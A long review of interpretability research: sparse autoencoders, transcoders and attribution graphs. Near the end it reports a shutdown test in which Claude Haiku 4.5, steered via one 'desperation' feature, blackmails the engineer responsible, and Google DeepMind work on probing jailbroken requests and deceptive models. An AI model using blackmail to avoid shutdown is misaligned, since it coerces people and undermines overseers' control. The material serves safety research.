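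More training data makes features more reproducible. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on between 5 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, using the same criterion as Paulo and Belrose. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the share of matching features was:

| Training tokens | ReLU | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
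| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

The diminishing returns in the paper's title apply to reconstruction, which often came close to the reference with 25 or 50 million tokens. Feature matching did not level off in this way. For the BatchTopK SAE, each doubling of the data added about 6 percentage points up to 25 million tokens, and the next doubling added 12. These matching figures may be too high, however. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched features have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be extremely unlikely unless both SAEs had started from the same random weights. Different starting weights would probably have lowered the match.

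### Scores that random features can reach

Reproducible features could still reflect the text rather than anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of a similar size, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and had a language model describe the features and test the descriptions. In many settings, the descriptions scored close to those for the trained models, especially for larger models.

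A transformer with random weights can't have learned any concepts, but it still gives each token its own vector, and its layers largely preserve the differences between tokens. An SAE can therefore find features that respond to a single token and are easy to describe. When Heap and colleagues replaced each token's vector with new random noise every time the token occurred, the description scores fell to about chance.

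Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In the random models, features at every depth responded to only one or a few tokens. The description scores did not reflect this effect of training. Heap and colleagues stress that SAEs on trained models may still find features of interest. Their result means that a high average description score is poor evidence of this.

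Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, the feature directions started at random and training could move each only slightly, to a cosine similarity of no less than 0.8 with its starting point. They compared this version with fully trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

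| Test | Fully trained | Kept near random start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact about a subject but not others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

An SAE can still learn a lot when its directions stay "near" their random starts, so these results are less damning than they look. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its start has turned by about 37°. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given concept, and turning it by 37° towards that concept raises their similarity to about 0.6. Training can also use any of the SAE's more than 70,000 directions.

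The stricter versions are more informative. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the feature directions completely, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to around 0.6. Fixing the encoder gave similar results. Training the directions freely therefore makes a clear difference on these two tests. But when the test was detecting a concept with one feature, the SAE with fixed random directions scored 0.70 at one sparsity level, as high as the fully trained one. With so many features to search, some will match almost any concept by chance.

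Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests and do not conclude that SAEs have failed. A fair test should measure how far a trained SAE outperforms such random versions. Favourable results need the same comparison. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, found that SAE features separate concepts better than the neurons of Gemma 2 2B and DeepSeek-R1 do. This leaves open how much of that advantage an SAE with random directions would share.

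### Artificial data with known features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial 100-dimensional activations, each generated from about 20 of 3,200 known feature directions. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and L0. When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, with BatchTopK finding 3 of the 3,200.

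They then made some features much more common than others, as in real text. All four designs now explained 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 percent of the features and the others 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common. The Matryoshka SAE found a few more of the moderately common features but missed some of the most common ones.

This test is hard because two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a dot product of 0.1, so 19 other active features produce interference of about 0.44 against a signal of 1. With 100 active features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the interference would be about 0.21. Korznikov and colleagues nonetheless expect real activations to be harder, because real features are correlated. TopK's success with equally common features shows that the directions were recoverable in principle, but a person could not have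 told from the variance explained alone which SAE had found them.

Chen and colleagues also tried their own method in the test mentioned earlier, where too high a k ruined a TopK SAE's recovery. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) describes the method, which divides the dictionary into groups and adjusts each feature's threshold until the feature is active at about its group's target frequency. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that the method recovered every feature when the targets covered the true frequencies, but only 3.9 percent when they did not. The true frequencies are unknown for a real language model.

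### Circles and curves

All these tests assume that each underlying feature is a single direction, but some structure inside language models seems to need more than one. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that models arrange the days of the week, and the months of the year, in circles. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a curved representation that Claude uses to count the characters in a line of text.

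A circle needs two dimensions. If day number d lies at an angle of d × 360°/7, its position is

(cos(360°d/7), sin(360°d/7))

Moving three days ahead is then a rotation of about 154°, whatever the starting day, and Sunday leads back to Monday without any special rule. An SAE could give each day its own feature and rebuild all seven points exactly, but the list of features would not show the order of the days or the rotation. To find these, a researcher would have to notice that the features' directions have a cosine similarity of 0.62 for neighbouring days and −0.90 for days three apart.

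A character count is harder for an SAE to capture because it can take many values. The SAE can only cut the curve that represents the count into stretches and give each stretch its own feature. A larger dictionary would make more and shorter stretches, so the features would keep splitting without reaching a natural unit. Paulo and Belrose suggest this might also explain part of the disagreement between seeds, since different SAEs could cut the same structure in different places.

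Curved structure doesn't rule out simple directions underneath, however. Suppose that a model has three perpendicular directions, for early, middle and late in the month, and that their strengths overlap:

| Day of the month | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 15 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 22 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 29 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) argues that the activations follow a bent path from one corner to the next, although every unit is an ordinary direction. It shows that small sets of SAE features can reproduce such shapes for dates and web colour codes. Describing the activations as a single shape can fit them as well as describing them as a set of separate directions. To decide between the two descriptions, a researcher would have to find out whether later layers use the whole shape, for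 instance by rotating it, or use each direction separately.

### The theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues offer the strongest case that SAEs can find a model's own units. They start from the assumption that a fixed set of directions exists, and that every activation is a sum of at most K of them:

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Here f(x) is the model's vector for a text x, the aᵢ are directions called atoms, and zᵢ(x) is the strength of atom i, which is usually zero. The atoms must be different enough that no two sparse combinations produce the same vector, and they must occur in many different combinations.

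From this they prove that the description is essentially unique. Any dictionary that fits the activations exactly with no more than K features per text must either be the same one or have more entries. A dictionary with fewer entries would need at least 2K features for some texts. Their intuition comes from vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent the word "sidewalktree". It saves a word on most days, but describing a tree in a field then takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". Separate words for tree and sidewalk are better once the situations vary enough.

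No real SAE is large enough to hold every atom, so the more useful result concerns dictionaries that are too small. Let pᵢ be the share of texts in which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms except the m most common. The recovery principle states that an SAE with m features will find atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant. The atoms left out act as a kind of noise, and an atom that is common enough compared with that noise comes out correctly. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, and the SAE should keep the atoms it has found and add rarer ones. The guarantee is weak, however. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², the number of atoms it covers grows only as the square root of m, so a dictionary four times larger is certain to find only twice as many. In their simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share.

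Peng and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. They trained the SAEs on 90 million texts processed by two embedding models, Nemotron and one from the Gemini family. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, which a search engine can compare with others.

The first prediction was that many features of a small SAE would reappear in every larger one. In the SAEs with 4,096 entries, 73 percent of the features for Gemini and 69 percent for Nemotron had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in all five larger SAEs.

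They also predicted that SAEs trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both. Between 26 and 59 percent of features matched across pairs of training sets. With principal component analysis, which depends heavily on the data, at most 15 percent of components matched, and usually about 1 percent did.

The third prediction is the most surprising. A general feature that disappears through splitting should return once the dictionary is large enough to hold it together with its more specific relatives. They followed a Gemini feature for texts that begin with "a", and checked how often it was active on some more specific beginnings:

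| Features in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The middle row looks like absorption. That SAE had separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as", and each contained part of the "a" direction. In the largest SAE, the general feature was again active almost everywhere, and all four beginnings also had their own features. Across three sets of nested categories (letters, places and species), average recovery at each level was best in one of the two largest SAEs.

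The SAEs differed in the number of active features as well as in size. The smaller ones could use 32 features per text, and the two largest could use 128. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller ones use 128 too, the dip in the middle disappeared, so too strict a limit on active features may be the main cause of splitting here. This fits with the Gemma results from Chanin and colleagues, who found more absorption in sparser SAEs. But they also found more absorption in larger dictionaries, and doubted that changing size or sparsity would be enough to remove it.

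The theory also accounts for much of the evidence against SAEs. The features that Paulo and Belrose found in all nine runs were mostly common ones, as the recovery principle suggests, while rare features differed between runs. Peng and colleagues explain mixed features as "molecules", combinations of atoms that a small dictionary doesn't have enough entries to separate. For example, one feature of a 4,096-entry SAE was active on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers, Kafka's *The Metamorphosis* and the Transformers toy franchise. The largest SAE had separate features for several of these.

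Still, the first two predictions were not very risky. The theory implies that SAEs should share some features but not how many, so a match of 30 percent would have fit it as well as one of 70 percent. The theory also assumes that atoms can describe activations exactly. For GPT-4, however, Gao and colleagues' formula implied that some error would remain however large the dictionary became. The remaining error might be noise or a sign of too few active features, or part of the activation might not be made of atoms.

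### What a test on generative models would need

An embedding model's vector is its final output, whereas a generative model's residual stream must also hold information for later layers. Features that are stable in an embedding model may therefore not be stable in a generative one. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) studies two generative models, Gemma and Llama, but defines its atoms differently and finds both neurons and SAE features inadequate.

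Peng and colleagues name residual streams as the next step. The obvious experiment is to train SAEs of many sizes on several layers of one language model, choose the number of active features carefully, and repeat the three tests. Public collections such as Gemma Scope already include several sizes, but Gemma Scope's developers told Paulo and Belrose that all its SAEs started from the same random seed. This could make features look more stable than they are, so the new SAEs would need different seeds. Running the same tests on a model with random weights would show how much of the stability comes from the text alone. The experiment would also need ablation, because a feature can recur in every SAE without affecting what the model writes.

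In Claude 3 Sonnet, a generative model, Templeton and colleagues found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio whose directions were close to that of the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Peng and colleagues think these features overlap because each contains the same atom for the San Francisco area, which the SAE couldn't separate because the sparsity penalty was too strong. They predict that the overlap should mostly disappear with a weaker penalty and a large enough dictionary. In their Gemini SAEs, the typical similarity between features for different beginnings with "a" fell from 0.14 to 0.01 as the dictionary grew from 32,768 to 131,072 features.

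## 2024 to 2026: connecting features into circuits

A list of active features does not explain how a model reaches its answer. Suppose features for Dallas, Texas and state capitals are all active when a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model may have worked out the state and then its capital, or it may have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, in which case the Texas feature could be active without affecting the answer. To find out, a researcher has to know which features affect which others.

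Connecting SAE features into circuits is hard because the MLP blocks between them are nonlinear. Take a neuron that outputs ReLU(a + b − 1.5), where a and b are the strengths of two earlier features. If b is 0, raising a from 0 to 1 doesn't change the output. If b is 1, the same change raises the output by 0.5, and if b is 2, it raises the output by 1. No single number describes the first feature's effect on this neuron, and a real MLP block has thousands of neurons.

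*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) used gradients to estimate how strongly SAE features affect each other and the model's output. A gradient is a slope at one point, so each estimate applies only to the prompt at hand and may be wrong for large changes in a feature's activation.

### A sparse stand-in for the MLP block

Dunefsky and colleagues (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced the MLP block with a transcoder, a wider network with few active features that they trained to imitate the block:

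z = ReLU(Wx + c)

ŷ = b + Dz

Here x is the input to the MLP block, and training minimises the squared difference between ŷ and the block's real output, plus a sparsity penalty. The equations are almost the same as for an SAE, but an SAE reconstructs its own input, so its features describe what an activation contains. A transcoder feature describes a step of computation, in which it detects a pattern in x and adds a vector to ŷ in response.

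Connections between transcoder features are simple. If feature i writes the vector dᵢ to the residual stream and a later feature j reads the stream with the vector wⱼ, the direct effect of i on j is

zᵢ × (dᵢ · wⱼ)

apart from a rescaling step. Only zᵢ depends on the prompt, while the dot product is fixed after training. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs.

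Models often carry the same information through many layers, and ordinary transcoders then need a separate feature for it at each layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) instead. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstruction for layer 3, for example, is a sum of contributions from the features of layers 1, 2 and 3:

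ŷ₃ = D₁→₃z₁ + D₂→₃z₂ + D₃→₃z₃

On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a path of length seven containing only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reduced this path to features in layer 1 and shortened the average path between the prompt and the output from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The largest Haiku CLT had about 235 active features per token and a reconstruction error of 21.7 percent. They estimated that training a 2-million-feature CLT for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 processor, and a 5-million-feature CLT for Gemma 2 9B about 3,800 hours.

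### From a prompt to a graph

Replacing every MLP block's output with the CLT's output gives a replacement model, which keeps the original's attention blocks. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement model had the same top next-token prediction as the original 50 percent of the time. The test was fairly hard because it used only tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. Errors also build up from layer to layer.

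A replacement model that disagrees with the original half the time is unreliable for explaining any particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it for each prompt they study. At every layer and token, they add an "error node" equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's version. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much weight each attention head gives to each earlier token) and the rescaling factors at their values in the original run. The corrected model's output on that prompt matches the original exactly, but only because the error nodes supply whatever the features missed. The graph doesn't show where an error node comes from or what it means.

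With attention frozen, one feature's direct effect on another is linear, and the strength of a connection, or edge, is

edge strength = activation of the source feature × connection weight

The connection weight adds up every direct route from source to target, whether it runs straight along the residual stream or through attention heads. Here is an invented example. A "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 on the token "Dallas". At the last token of the prompt, an attention head gives "Dallas" a weight of 0.3. After the head has transformed the feature's output vector, the dot product of that vector with the input vector of a "Texas" feature is 2. The connection weight is then 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, and the edge strength is 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. Suppose that the "Texas" feature has three other inputs:

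| Source | Activation | Connection weight | Edge strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| "state" | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| "country" | 2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Error node | n/a | n/a | 0.6 |

The edges into the "Texas" feature add up to 3.2. If its threshold is 1, it is active with a strength of 3.2. Without the "Dallas" feature, its input would be 0.8 and it would be inactive.

The result is an attribution graph, a map of which features drove which others on one prompt. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is to prune the graph. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total for all edges into the same target, which gives that edge's share of the target's input. In the example, "Dallas" supplies 60 percent of the input to "Texas". If "Texas" supplies half of the input to a feature that promotes "Austin", the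 path from "Dallas" to that feature has a weight of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A node's influence is the sum of the weights of all its paths to the output. By default, they keep the most influential nodes that together account for about 80 percent of the total influence, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. For one prompt with a made-up acronym, this left 55 nodes, while a threshold of 95 percent left 236.

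A researcher then groups related features by hand. In another acronym test, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and three features responded to "Digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for this task, so the researchers treated the three features as one unit. They tried to automate this step, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

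The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers change a group of features in the original model, usually by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal values, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. This adds a feature's output vector to a stream that the next feature reads linearly, so a direct connection is almost guaranteed to appear to work. The informative results are the effects further along, especially on the model's answer.

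### Four cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles a range of tasks. In the graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" led to "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". The graph also connected "Dallas" directly to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

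Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those that promote the name of a capital, and the model named other state capitals. In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas. The model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not have produced. The researchers had labelled and grouped the features before they measured the effects of these changes.

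#### Choosing a rhyme in advance

In the second case, the model had to write a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its second line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model considered possible rhymes in advance, even though it writes one token at a time.

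These features affected more than the last word. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". Of the tokens where they tried replacing both words with "green", only the line break worked. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding the features for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in the chosen word 70 percent of the time.

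The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either the model does not always choose its rhyme in advance, or the CLT has no feature for some of the words.

#### Adding 36 and 59

The model adds two-digit numbers by two parallel routes. For 36 + 59, one route estimates the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives about 92. The other works out the last digit from 6 and 9, and gets 5. Combining the two gives 95. Suppressing the features for the final 6 left the estimate mostly intact but changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91, so this account is not quite complete.

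The last-digit route uses features that work like entries in an addition table, for example "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". These features are necessary because a single feature cannot detect a sum directly from the operands. Its input is a number that depends on the first operand plus a number that depends on the second. If the input is high enough to activate the feature for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be high enough for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the inputs for the first two sums add up to the same total as the inputs for the last two. A feature for "the sum is 5" therefore needs an earlier step that combines the operands.

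The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text with no written sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This method does not match the routes in the graph.

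#### Knowing when to answer

The model answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but said it could find no record of Michael Batkin, an invented person. The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Jordan's name activates features for familiar people and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features. Since Batkin's name does not trigger this suppression, the "can't answer" features stay active.

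Turning up the "known answer" features for Batkin made the model name an apparently random sport, such as chess. The same circuit may explain some false answers that occur without any intervention. For example, the model attributed a famous image-recognition paper to the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who did not write it. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

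Contrary to prediction, turning up the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Many of the changes that did work required setting features far above their normal values. The circuit therefore seems to be only part of the mechanism.

### How much a graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues chose these examples because the method had worked on them. They estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs covered only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

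Error nodes are one limit on what these graphs can explain. The 18-layer model completes the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". In that case, 61 percent of the influence on the output could be traced through features back to the prompt, and the other 39 percent came from error nodes. With ordinary transcoders, only 37 percent could be traced back. In a worse case, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, using scrambled spelling in the request, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

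A graph also omits inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can matter. For example, the "can't answer" features are inactive or only weakly active when the model names Jordan's sport. Lindsey and colleagues found the role of these features by comparing prompts about a known and an unknown person, but a researcher needs to suspect what the difference might be before making such a comparison.

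Feature splitting makes it harder to generalise from one graph to another. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and features were active on fewer of the prompts as the cross-layer transcoder got larger.

They also measured how well graphs predict the effects of interventions. Over 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and recorded how much each later feature changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's predictions, which suggests that strong connections in a graph usually correspond to real effects. One layer after a change, the corrected replacement model and the original had shifted in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

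*Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a free library that lets researchers outside Anthropic use the method on open models. They can also do so through the Neuronpedia website, which lists replications and extensions by researchers at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind.

### Why a model attends to one word

Freezing the attention patterns makes the graphs linear, but it also removes part of the explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph showed that the answer came from the earlier "Sally" token, but not why the model attended to that token, which is the interesting part.

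Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a partial repair four months later. An attention head gives each earlier token a score based on two activations, one at the current token (the query) and one at the earlier token (the key). Writing both activations as sums of features splits the score into a sum over pairs of features:

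score = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ kⱼ Mᵢⱼ + terms for biases and errors

Here qᵢ is the strength of feature i at the current token, and kⱼ is the strength of feature j at the earlier token. The head's weights and the features' directions determine Mᵢⱼ. If qᵢ is 2, kⱼ is 3 and Mᵢⱼ is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. The pair adds nothing if either feature is absent.

In the heads that copied "Sally", much of the attention score came from features for the names of aunts and uncles at both tokens. When Kamath and colleagues removed the feature for these names from "Sally" in 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads, the model predicted common names for aunts instead. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the relevant heads attended to a "correct answer" feature on the option 1945. The researchers could change the model's choice by suppressing the feature there and adding it to another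 option.

The repair has drawbacks. Two CLT features many layers apart can be connected through an enormous number of chains of attention heads, so Kamath and colleagues used SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and traced connections only between neighbouring layers. This makes connections through the MLP blocks nonlinear, the problem that transcoders were meant to solve. They also explained each token's score separately, although the attention a token receives depends on how its score compares with all the others.

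Neuronpedia announced circuit tracing with attention in April 2026, but according to *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, a paper from the same year, the field still lacks tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token. The paper's method looks for small groups of directions in which queries and keys match, without first splitting the activations into SAE features.

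### The same output by a different method

Because a transcoder imitates a computation, it may produce the right output by a different method, as two programs can sort the same list with different algorithms. If so, its predictions may fail on unfamiliar inputs, which are often the ones that matter for safety. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, wrote that he had underestimated how big a change it was to move from SAEs to transcoders.

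Olah built a small example in which a transcoder learns a feature that the original model lacks. The original model takes a list of numbers and outputs the absolute value of each, using one neuron for positive values and another for negative values. A transcoder trained on random inputs finds these same units. Olah then made 5 percent of the training inputs identical, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned a new feature that detects this input and produces the whole correct output, because one active feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than three.

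For example, suppose the new feature has the strength ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes that number to the first three outputs. On the repeated input, it correctly gives (1, 1, 1). If the first input is raised to 1.1, the original model gives (1.1, 1, 1), but the transcoder gives (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). An attribution graph based on this transcoder would wrongly show each output depending on all three inputs.

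To remove the memorised feature, Olah added a term to the training loss that penalises the transcoder when its outputs respond differently from the original's to small changes in the input. The feature disappeared, although some other features were still slightly off. He does not think a transcoder for a real model should match the original's responses perfectly, because some of them may be by-products of superposition.

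CLTs can also leave out intermediate steps in a circuit, because an early feature can write directly to a much later layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper, demonstrates this on a toy model made of true/false operations, where the real circuit is known. The CLT matched the model's output but turned multi-step circuits into sums of one-step circuits. Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a possible case in the Copenhagen example. With ordinary transcoders, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then strengthened each other over several layers, but the CLT's graph showed none of this.

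The model may use an intermediate step even if a CLT's graph doesn't show one. The Dallas result is less exposed to this problem, because a bias towards shortcuts would tend to hide the "Texas" step rather than invent it. Researchers also made the swap to California in the original model. To avoid relying on an imitation of the model at all, researchers can build circuits from the model's own neurons or train models with very few connections.

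### Connections that have no effect

An attribution graph covers one prompt. To predict what a model will do on others, a researcher would want a map of connections that holds for all prompts. The connection between two CLT features has a fixed part, which is the dot product of what one writes and what the other reads. These fixed weights are the same for every prompt, but many of them have no effect on the model's behaviour.

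Interference weights, as Ameisen and colleagues call them, arise because millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so almost any two features overlap a little. If two features are never active on the same text, the weight between them can be large without affecting anything, and training creates no pressure to remove it. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen's team found that a significant share of the largest positive weights, those beyond the 99.9999th percentile, connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding such weights was their main reason for studying single prompts.

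One way to filter them out is to take into account how often features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues use a measure called TWERA (target-weighted expected residual attribution):

TWERA = weight × average(source × target) / average(target)

Here "source" and "target" are the activations of the two features, averaged over a large body of text. The fraction is the source's typical strength when the target is active. A connection with a weight of 5 scores 0 if its source is never active with the target, while one with a weight of 0.5 scores 2 if its source has a typical strength of 4. For a feature that makes the 18-layer model name a game, many of the largest raw weights connected it to unrelated features, but the connections with the highest TWERA scores mostly made sense.

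TWERA works badly for suppression. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active together and the connection scores 0, however important it is. The measure could therefore miss connections like the one that stops Claude from declining to answer questions about Michael Jordan.

### Two features for green

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers tested whether a feature's later connections can show what it does. They asked a model for the colour of grass, and it answered "Green". Two CLT features in similar middle layers were active on the same token. Both responded to text about the colour green, mostly in computer code, and promoted words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect.

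The downstream features with the highest TWERA scores for each feature explained the difference. The feature that changed the answer was connected to features for naming colours in several languages, including one that makes the model say "green". The other was connected to features for hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours on web pages. This suggested that the second feature should matter when the prompt asks for a hex code. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and suppressed the second feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

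They then collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike by the usual descriptions. In each group, suppressing only one of the features changed the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features by how likely they were to be that one, and the researchers repeated the test with the features in different orders. The score was

(rank of the correct feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

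so 0 is perfect, and guessing would average 0.5. The results depended on what Opus could see about each feature:

| Information | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate the feature most | 0.457 |
| These texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| These texts and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Opus did little better than guessing when given only the texts that activate a feature most strongly, which are the basis for most labels. Information about downstream features helped more than information about promoted tokens, but Opus often got the ranking wrong even with all the information. Ten groups are too few to measure the improvement precisely, and Anthropic presented the work as preliminary.

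The researchers also tried the method on a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises this as a test and refuses to use blackmail. Several features seemed to represent desperation, but most were connected to features for discussing it, and only one had connections that suggested acting on it. When the researchers turned that feature up, the model used blackmail. Turning up the others had no effect.

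## 2025: sparse autoencoders compared with simpler methods

In early 2025, several groups tested whether SAEs were useful in practice. If SAEs find the concepts a model uses, they should help with tasks that other methods can already do, such as detecting a concept from a model's activations or steering the model towards it.

### Harmful requests in disguise

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported trying to detect harmful user requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, even when the requests included a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around a model's refusals. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, for example by asking the model to count the words in a harmful text. The 4,046 training examples used four jailbreaks and two kinds of these harmless prompts. Another 3,850 examples, from other collections, used jailbreaks and kinds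 of harmless prompt that did not occur in training.

The researchers expected SAEs to do well on the unfamiliar examples. An ordinary linear probe, which they call a dense probe, can use every number in the activation, so it may pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training texts. A probe limited to a few interpretable features should have fewer chances to do so.

The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful example gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples. Probes that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features fitted it almost perfectly but did distinctly worse than the dense probe on the unfamiliar examples. This was the opposite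 of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Reconstruction error explains part of the result. When Smith and colleagues trained a dense probe on an SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, its score fell by 0.001 on the training data but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar examples. The SAE had lost information that mattered mainly for new kinds of prompt. They also considered that harmful intent might not be one of the model's own concepts, or any simple combination of them, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no feature for it. They can't tell from their experiment whether this is true or the SAE learned the concept badly.

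Smith and colleagues gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority and turned to other subjects, including models that researchers deliberately train to deceive. This result alone would not have changed their plans, but other groups had also reported poor results on probing, steering and unlearning (removing knowledge from a model), and problems such as absorption were accumulating. The team still expected SAEs to be useful in some situations, but suspected that the field had invested too much in them. Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later.

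### 113 datasets and better baselines

SAEs might have been unsuited to just that one task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes.

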